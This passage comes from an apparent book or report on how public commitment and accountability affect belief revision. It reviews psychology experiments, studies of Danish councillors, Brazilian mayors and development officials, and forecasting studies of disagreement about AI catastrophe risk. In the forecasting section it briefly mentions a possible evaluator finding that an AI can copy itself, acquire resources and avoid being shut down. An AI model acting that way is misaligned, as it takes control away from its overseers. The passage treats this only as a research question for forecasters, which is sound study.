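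The five-cars estimate shows why keeping a policy view after its first evidence is corrected isn't always belief perseverance. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* cut the number 88-fold and still urged researchers to measure and publish their energy use. *Misinformation by Omission* also corrects the popular reading of the number while calling for more openness. Someone who wants AI companies to disclose their emissions can accept both corrections, since doubt about the true figures is a reason for disclosure. But someone who wanted to tax every training run because each one pollutes as much as five cars would need a new argument.

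## How public commitment makes a position harder to revise

The students in the firefighter experiments gave their estimates anonymously, so they had no public position to defend. The adviser has one because she signed a public letter. To isolate the effect of signing, a researcher would need to compare people who hold the same view and differ only in whether they have put it on record.

### Writing a judgement down

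Deutsch and Gerard (1955) came close to this in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment*, using a task with little room for honest disagreement. Students at New York University had to say which of three lines matched another line in length. Each student made two series of 18 judgements, and on 12 in each series all the others appeared to give the same wrong answer. In one version the students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and an accomplice controlled the lights that showed them the others' supposed answers. The researchers counted how often each student gave the group's wrong answer, out of a possible 24.

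Some students wrote down their answers before they saw anyone else's. One group used a Magic Pad, a pad that wipes clean when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased each answer after the trial. Another group wrote on a sheet of paper that they did not sign and later threw away. A third group signed the sheet and knew that the experimenter would collect it.

| What students did before seeing the group's answers | Average number of errors that followed the group |
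|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet | 1.38 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down an answer that nobody else would see made about a third fewer errors than students who wrote nothing. Writing the answer on paper cut errors by more than three quarters, and signing the paper made no further difference. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet felt as if other people could see it. But the sheet also kept every earlier answer in front of the student, so the effect may have come from the answers' permanence rather than an imagined audience. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each group had only 11 to 13 students.

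Commitment made the students in Deutsch and Gerard's study more accurate because the group was wrong. If the students had been wrong and the group right, commitment would presumably have kept them from correcting their answers, but the study did not test that.

The researchers tested loyalty to a group in another anonymous version of the experiment, in which nobody wrote anything down. They promised theatre tickets to the five groups out of twenty that made the fewest errors. Students followed the others' wrong answers 12.47 times on average, more than twice as often as students with no prize to win, although each error hurt their own group's chances. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members. An open letter may have both effects, since it ties the adviser to her own judgement and to the other signatories.

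### Thinking before and after taking a stand

Unlike matching lines, technology policy is mostly a matter of argument. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed that their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on an issue before rating the policy, and half did so afterwards.

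Coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who said only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3, and higher scores required some account of how such considerations related to each other.

| Expected audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a stand | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a stand |
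|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a stand, and did not know what their audience thought, considered more sides of the issue than people with no audience. Tetlock and colleagues think they were trying to anticipate objections. But people who had already taken a stand wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts when they expected an audience, apparently to prepare a defence.

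The top row of the table comes closest to showing what publicity adds. The researchers had predicted that taking a stand would simplify people's thinking even in private, but it did not. A private stand may have had a different effect, because people with no audience listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after taking a stand and 1.75 before, and most participants leaned liberal. They seem to have thought of more support for their view while still considering the other side.

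An audience does not always help people who are still undecided. Participants who knew their partner's views, and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative partner averaged 4.37, compared with 4.80 for participants who expected no partner.

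All the complexity scores were low, so even the most self-critical group mostly saw one side. The experiment also gave people no new evidence, so it shows that committed people prepare a defence, but not that they refuse to update. Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot measures partly addresses this, since people who knew which side they had to argue for took in the same information differently.

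Tetlock later said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, but that accountability helps when people respect their audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. An adviser questioned by a parliamentary committee about a letter she signed two years ago may respect the committee, but she probably knows what its members think, and they have called her in to justify the letter.

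### Putting more into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students each played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive research money, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions. On average, students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the division that was funded first between $8 million and $10 million.

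Having chosen a division affected students' later funding much more when the division had done badly than when it had done well. A student presumably sees promise in the division she picks, and might reasonably keep funding it after a few bad years for that reason, but the same reason should lead her to favour it after good years too.

Staw, Barsade and Koput looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), which followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Changes among outside directors, who had not run the lending, did not have this effect.

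The bank study is valuable because real money and careers were at stake, but it doesn't show who judged the loans better. A new manager also has a motive to write loans off early, since people will blame his predecessor for losses reported in his first few months, and any loan that later recovers will make him look good. Some banks may have replaced their managers because they had already decided to write off bad loans. The study does show that the people who made the loans were slower to give up on them than their successors, which is one reason to let someone else review a failing project.

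Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled about 35 years of research on escalation of commitment in the meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found that people responsible for the original decision tended to escalate more, but responsibility was only one of many influences. The money already spent and how close the project was to completion also mattered.

Having an audience can make escalation worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list greater commitment to sunk costs (money that can't be recovered) among the harmful effects of accountability. They also cite research in which accountability made people take evidence against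 their hypotheses more seriously. The experiment on policy issues suggests that the effect of accountability depends largely on whether people have already committed themselves.

### Three explanations

Suppose the adviser reads the favourable drone trials and still defends her letter. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs and actions conflict. Her signature conflicts with the idea that drones are safe, and since she can't unsign the letter, she relieves the discomfort by doubting the trials. A second explanation is that she wants to appear consistent, because people look down on those who seem unsure of their views. The third is that she wants to protect her reputation for reliability and has correctly judged that admitting a mistake would damage it.

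Concern for reputation can discourage even an unbiased adviser from admitting a mistake. Suppose half of a ministry's advisers have good judgement and half have poor judgement. The early positions of good advisers turn out to be wrong 20% of the time, and those of poor advisers 60% of the time. If all advisers admitted their mistakes, three times as many admissions would come from poor advisers as from good ones, so the minister's confidence that a particular adviser had good judgement should fall from 50% to 25% when she admitted a mistake. She could update perfectly on the drone trials and still have a reason to keep quiet about it. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut formalise this argument in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989), in which a manager continues with a failing project because dropping it would reveal that he had chosen badly.

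The adviser's incentive to stay silent about a mistake depends on what the minister believes and what he can find out. If the truth about drones will come out next year anyway, she gains only a few months by staying silent. If the minister thinks that poor advisers seldom notice their mistakes, admitting one might even raise his opinion of her.

If the cause is dissonance, her credence could change to fit her signature even if nobody else ever saw the letter. If she wants to appear consistent or protect her reputation, her credence may fall to 30% while her public position stays the same. Dissonance would be the more serious problem for anyone who relies on her private advice, because she would sincerely give the minister a biased estimate. But the experiment on ballot measures suggests that defending a position in public can also affect what a person privately believes, so the other two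 motives could bias her advice too.

None of the three explanations fits all the experiments. Students who wrote on the erasable pad had no reputation at stake, yet they stuck to their answers more than students who wrote nothing. Dissonance alone does not explain why insecure jobs and a sceptical board made escalation worse in Fox and Staw's experiment. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the people who prepared a defence were about to talk to another participant, so they had little reputation at risk. A general wish to look consistent fits that result better than a calculation about their careers.

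### Testing cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they try to reduce it. In a common test, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Students who felt free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for the conflict, so they should reduce their discomfort by coming to agree with what they wrote. Students whom the experimenter told to write the essay have an excuse, so their views should change less.

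One such experiment, by Croyle and Cooper in 1983, had 30 participants in three groups. Its estimated effect was more than five times the size typical in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with improvements in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and recruited 4,898 people. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee considering the change. One group was first told they were free to refuse, and signed a form about the release of their arguments to the committee. The other was simply told to write. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

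Students then rated their support for the increase from 1 to 9. Those who had chosen to argue for it averaged 2.60 and those instructed to do so averaged 2.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but feeling freer did not change their attitudes. Students who had written about other topics averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees seemed to raise support by about half a point, though nearly everyone remained firmly opposed.

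Discomfort may not have caused even this small shift. Students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other topics. But among students who had freely agreed to argue for the increase, those who felt most conflicted supported it least afterwards. A simple version of the theory predicts that they would change the most. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not design the study to examine feelings, and students who had come to support the increase may have felt less conflicted as a result. The students may also have persuaded themselves simply by spending five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees.

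Critics replied that the students given an instruction had still felt fairly free, rating their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who were members of the replication team, answer in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had found even higher ratings in the equivalent group and were still presented as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer were more favourable to it. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free when writing in favour of them and also been harder to persuade.

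The earlier evidence looks weak by comparison. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred such experiments, going back to 1967. Most had fewer than 25 people in each group, and none was preregistered. They agree that their result does not disprove the theory, since they tested only one method of studying it. But they worry that no result could disprove it if its defenders can always say people relieved their discomfort in some way nobody measured.

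### The group that expected a flood

*When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the best-known case of people defending a failed public commitment. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group. According to the book, the members had done little recruiting beforehand, but after the flood failed to arrive they kept their faith and began to spread it eagerly.

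Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar (not the Princeton philosopher of the same name), disputes nearly all of this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. He shows that the group was recruiting months before the prophesied date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor at a university health centre, published the prophecy in a magazine in September and lost his job for promoting it. The researchers' own notes describe members trying vigorously to convert five visiting boys.

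The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers believed Riecken had special spiritual importance, and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to come, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "given up just about everything" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and it was only after this that Martin wrote the message saying the group's goodness had prevented the flood.

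Laughead's speech describes commitment vividly, but he gave it to a man who was asking him for reassurance. The group broke up soon afterwards. Kelly finds no sign that Martin or the Laugheads kept promoting the prophecy, although they still believed in aliens and wrote for readers who would probably have welcomed it. He also cites studies of other religious groups in which failed predictions reduced conviction or recruitment.

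The evidence that members stopped believing is weaker. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly reads these remarks as backing down. They could also be attempts to make the prophecy seem less wrong, which would fit either dissonance or a wish to save face. Kelly accepts that members kept defending their beliefs for several days, but the case no longer supports the claim that public failure made the group more committed and more eager to recruit over the long term.

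A commenter on the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* says that, on Kelly's account, Festinger and his colleagues illustrate their theory better than Martin did, because they vigorously promoted their prediction even though it had failed. But Kelly thinks they knowingly misrepresented the events. If so, they had not persuaded themselves that their claims were true, and a wish to protect their careers would explain their behaviour better than dissonance would.

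The evidence supports only a fairly modest version of cognitive dissonance theory. People do feel uncomfortable when they argue against their own views, and doing so shifts their attitudes slightly, but it is unclear whether the discomfort causes the shift. Many psychologists thought the effect depended on people freely choosing to make the argument, but a large replication found no sign of this. The theory's most famous case is also unreliable. Other methods of studying dissonance may yet hold up under similar tests. For now, cognitive dissonance is only a guess at why an official clings to a policy. Her audience and her responsibility for the policy are better-supported explanations.

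### Letters, books and votes

Participants in these experiments had made their commitments only minutes earlier, mostly about things they could forget by evening. People may still associate the adviser with a signed letter on drones ten years later, and her employer, her friends and the newspapers can all quote it to her, so the experiments may understate the pressure on her to keep her position. They may also make her position seem more arbitrary than it is. Participants who rated a policy before writing anything down had little time to think about it first, whereas she may have spent months on the evidence before she signed. Part of what looks like defensiveness could therefore be justified confidence.

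A letter, like the signed sheet, is permanent and carries a name, but somebody else usually drafts it. That gives a signatory some room to change her position, because she can say that she agreed with the letter's general aim and not with every sentence. She may have less room if she feels an obligation to her fellow signatories, as some of the students did to their group.

A book contains hundreds of pages of the author's own arguments. The experiment closest to writing a book is the one on tuition fees, in which five minutes of writing shifted students' opinions by half a point, but those students were arguing against their own views. Most authors already believe what they are writing, so any self-persuasion would make them more certain. None of these experiments measured how much more certain they would become, or tested what happens when an author's income and reputation come to depend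 on the book.

A vote in parliament is public and permanent, and it leaves no room for qualifications. Party leaders often tell members how to vote. Dissonance theory predicts that members who vote freely will come to believe in a law more than those who vote under orders, but the replication gives little reason to expect this. Staw's experiment may be a better comparison, because a member who voted for the drone licensing scheme shares responsibility for it and will have to decide whether to give it more money if it starts to fail. A member elected afterwards is more like the new bank manager, who could write off a bad loan without admitting a mistake of his own.

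## How politicians, officials and forecasters respond to new evidence

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or survey volunteers. The people who decide technology policy differ from them in ways that could make them better or worse at judging evidence. A councillor who reads performance figures every month ought to interpret them better than a student, and she has to live with the results of a mistake. But she probably also holds firmer opinions than most voters, and voters elected her partly because of those opinions.

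### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part in experiments. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and care for the elderly, and councillors often disagree about whether private suppliers should provide such services. The researchers first measured each councillor's view on this. They then gave some councillors invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, and others similar figures for two road maintenance suppliers. As in the German experiments on AI, respondents had to work out percentages to see which school or supplier had done better (84% satisfied against 75%). Some saw the two options with neutral labels, while others saw them labelled "public" and "private".

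With neutral labels, 73 to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no clear difference. With the real labels, councillors whose views best fitted the right answer gave it 84 to 98% of the time, depending on the table, compared with 38 to 61% for those whose views fitted it worst. When the researchers repeated the experiments with 1,006 members of the Danish public, views affected answers about as much as they had among councillors.

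Difficulty with the sum may explain part of the German results, but it is less likely to explain these, because about three quarters of the councillors got the sum right when the labels were neutral. The researchers had told everyone that the figures were fictitious and asked them to judge by those figures alone. A councillor might still have let his experience of private schools influence his answer, but that would have been sensible only if the question had been about private schools in general.

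The researchers expected that more evidence would reduce the bias. In a third experiment, councillors saw success rates at a public and a private rehabilitation centre for one, three or five kinds of injury. The same centre did better on every kind, by about 83% to 75%. When the private centre was ahead, the councillors who most favoured private provision answered correctly more often than those who least favoured it, by 28 percentage points with one kind of injury and 50 points with five. The gap also grew when the public centre was ahead, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often when they had more figures. Those who disliked it did about as badly with five sets of figures as with one, so giving politicians more figures may help only those who already agree with what the figures show.

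### Making councillors justify their answers

Politicians constantly have to explain themselves to committees, journalists and voters, and many people hope this makes them more careful with evidence. Another experiment tested this idea on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public, using satisfaction figures for two providers of elderly care. Before seeing the figures, some participants learned they would have to write an argument for their answer, aimed at someone who disagreed. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers among people whose views conflicted most and least with the right answer.

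| | Right answer most unwelcome | Right answer most welcome | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify an answer made councillors' views affect their answers more. It seems to have had the opposite effect on the public, although that result was only borderline statistically significant. Councillors still made an effort when they had to justify themselves. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to read about two schools, and those who had to justify their choice spent 29 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24 seconds for the rest.

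This fits the finding by Tetlock and his colleagues that people who expect an audience think more carefully before they take a stand, and prepare a defence afterwards. Most councillors had presumably taken a stand on private provision long before the survey arrived. The extra bias appeared only among those who had held office for at least five years, not among those first elected the year before. Interest in politics doesn't seem to explain it, since among the public, bias fell most in the most politically interested people. The researchers had not designed the study to test either comparison, so both are only suggestive.

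In their written arguments, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often brought up other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not. These considerations are legitimate, because a supplier can have happier clients and still be the worse choice, but it looks suspicious that experienced councillors raised them mainly when the figures were unwelcome.

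The experiment can't show whether these councillors misread the figures or only gave an answer they were willing to defend. A politician who has to argue with an opponent about which supplier "performs best" may name the one his party supports while knowing that another had the higher percentage. The distinction matters a good deal to an official deciding whether a private briefing is worth arranging, though it makes little difference to someone counting votes on the council.

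### Officials who read impact studies

Officials do not stand for election, so they have less reason to defend a party's line. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, most recruited through workshops on evaluating development programmes or at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning government programme officers, monitoring specialists and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or "policy practitioners", such as the banks' operational staff.

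Each person considered programmes that might raise school enrolment, such as free school meals, and divided 100% probability among a range of possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how certain they were. They then imagined that there were two new studies. One study's result was randomly set two percentage points above or below the person's own average estimate. Some people also saw a confidence interval, a range that indicates how precise a result is, which the researchers randomly made narrow or wide. Everyone then divided the probability again.

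Policymakers began with the highest expectations and were the most certain, although they reported knowing less about the programmes than the researchers did. All three groups revised their views more in response to good news than bad. The typical participant responded as if a study had found an effect about a quarter of a percentage point better than the one it reported. Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

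Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases might, over time, affect someone reading six studies of a programme, about as many as a topic in development economics usually has. In the simulation, a typical biased reader ended up slightly too optimistic and much too confident. This reader expected enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader, and was 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the unbiased reader.

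The evidence of optimism is not very strong. Only 55% of responses put a weight between 0 and 1 on the new studies, and the rest moved away from the evidence or past it. Some of these respondents may have struggled with the sliders. When Vivalt and Coville included only responses between 0 and 1, the difference between how people responded to good and bad news shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance.

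Policymakers, practitioners and researchers showed no significant difference in bias. With fewer than a hundred policymakers, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign here that researchers are much better at absorbing research. The three groups disagreed mainly because they started from different beliefs. People paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw how many people it had covered than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval.

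The precision of the evidence did affect a decision about real money. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. People who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money, and people who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less.

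### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Unlike these experiments, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tracked officials after they returned to work. The study took place in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. The researchers worked with an association of municipalities whose conferences attract thousands of local politicians.

Their first experiment measured the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could bid them for the result of a real study. Nearly everyone bid some, and the average bid was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. After seeing the result, officials gave it about one third of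 the weight in their new estimate and gave their earlier belief about two thirds.

Officials' reactions varied widely around that average. About 28% did not change their estimates, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% moved past it. Rounding explains some of this, because officials could report their estimates only in fairly coarse steps. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than a simple Bayesian calculation would suggest. The Colombian study had about eleven times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs.

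Hjort and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning and found little. Whether officials began enthusiastic or doubtful, they did not give extra weight to results that matched their views. On average, they also reacted about equally to good and bad news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's finding. Both estimates are imprecise, so the two studies may not disagree much.

The second experiment tested whether research could change policy. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in late 2016 to a 45-minute session about studies showing that people pay more tax after receiving a reminder letter. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality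 sent reminders by an estimated 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, this implies a difference of only about 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups.

The mayors may have been persuaded by something other than the evidence, such as learning that such letters existed, being reminded that they needed the money, or hearing respected people recommend the idea. Hjort and colleagues consider these possibilities and think the research mattered. A third of the municipalities without invitations already used reminders, so the idea was fairly familiar. The session also did not lead mayors to adopt another common method of raising tax compliance, which a general reminder about money might have done.

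Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive, and they bring in money that mayors want. A mayor could accept the research without admitting a mistake or annoying his party. The Danish councillors faced figures on a question that had divided their parties for decades. This difference probably explains why one group looks biased and the other open to evidence, more than anything about Denmark or Brazil does. Holding office does not seem to protect people from motivated reasoning, but it doesn't stop them from responding to research either. A council that had never debated the drone licensing scheme might respond like the Brazilian mayors, while one that had fought an election over it might respond like the Danish councillors.

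### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Forecasters have a particular reason to be accurate, because someone eventually scores their answers. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, and 89 experts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI experts or superforecasters, even though participants were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

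Some readers suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other, or that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore organised a smaller, more intense study in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration (a joint study by people who disagree), and published the results in early 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks on it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

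The participants were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they tried to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

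The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of those six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments: GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly.

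The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points, but the two changes are much closer in size when measured by the evidence Bayes' rule would require. Going from 25% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and going from 0.10% to 0.12% takes a ratio of 1.2. Someone might reasonably make either change after hearing a slightly surprising fact. The remaining gap between the groups was much larger. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if it was not.

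### The search for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger question. They wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. Together with the participants, they came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of the four most promising.

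For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then calculate the forecast if the answer was no, because a person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts for yes and no, weighted by the probability of each answer. In one example from the report, someone whose current forecast is 25% thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes, and a yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%. A no must then raise it to 29.7%, since 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25.

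The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect her estimate to move. If she now gives an outcome a 0.1% probability, she cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will put it above 1% in 2030, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already contributes 0.1% to her expected estimate. Her estimate may still move a long way if something she thought very unlikely happens.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group said they would relax somewhat if years went by without one. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer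 to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

The two groups' strongest cruxes also differed. The concerned participants' were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Settling a question that mattered to one group would often do little to change the other's view. Some of the most popular topics of public debate, including AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were weak cruxes for both.

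Most of the questions will resolve in 2030. The METR question can resolve as yes whenever an evaluator makes the finding, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline. Even a yes may not settle much, since people can disagree about whether a system has met the definition. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one criterion was far harder than the others for the most advanced models, which run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. Rosenberg and colleagues add that a participant who already fears AI may picture an alarming yes, such as a system resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a system that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

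### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding explains at most some of the disagreement. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the concerned position, had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding.

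The two sides agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics not until about 2450. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 was therefore about how quickly AI would bring about such changes.

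The disagreement reflected more general differences in outlook. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is very hard. The concerned group began with the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on their continents, and was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. One commenter doubted that this willingness reflected a worldview, because nobody had checked whether the group trusted such arguments on other subjects. If it trusted them only about AI, that could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record will naturally favour the other side.

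Social influence may also have played a part. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to follow their friends to fit in. That would be reasonable as long as the colleagues were not all waiting for each other to change their minds first.

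Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a further possibility but did not test for it. A commenter argued that the concerned side had more to lose, because if they are right about AI they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1% to 2 or 3% and lose little. But the superforecasters have reputations for good judgement to protect, and all eleven sceptics had already recorded low forecasts in the tournament. As with the AI researchers and their critics, we cannot tell from the existence of a motive whether it determined someone's view.

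The small changes also don't show whether participants weighed the arguments fairly. A person should change her credence only if an argument contains something she had not already taken into account. Most of the sceptics had spent four months on these questions the year before, and some of the concerned participants worked on them for a living, so by April 2023 they may have heard little that was new. If so, even a fair reader would have changed her credence as little as a stubborn one. The study had no independent measure of how strong the new arguments were.

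Even if an opponent's arguments are familiar, the fact that a careful person with a good record still disagrees after 80 hours is some evidence that one has missed something. A participant who gave that no weight would need a reason to think her own side's judgement was better. One group's median is more than 150 times the other's, so at least one group was badly wrong about the probability. An error that large doesn't necessarily mean bias, and the study gives no way to tell which group was wrong.

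### What forecasters did when events moved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard tests, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

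| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had, so each result alone favours the experts' picture of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of between two and four. Faster progress in general would produce all four results at once, so it would be a mistake to multiply the ratios together, which would give about 65.

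The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group were more accurate than a simple forecast of no change.

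The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw. The adversarial collaboration suggests why sceptics who underestimated AI might still keep a low forecast of catastrophe. Its sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux for them. They said so in 2023, before the results came in, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse. But some of them had also argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Anyone who relied on that argument has a reason to raise their forecast, though the results don't show by how much.

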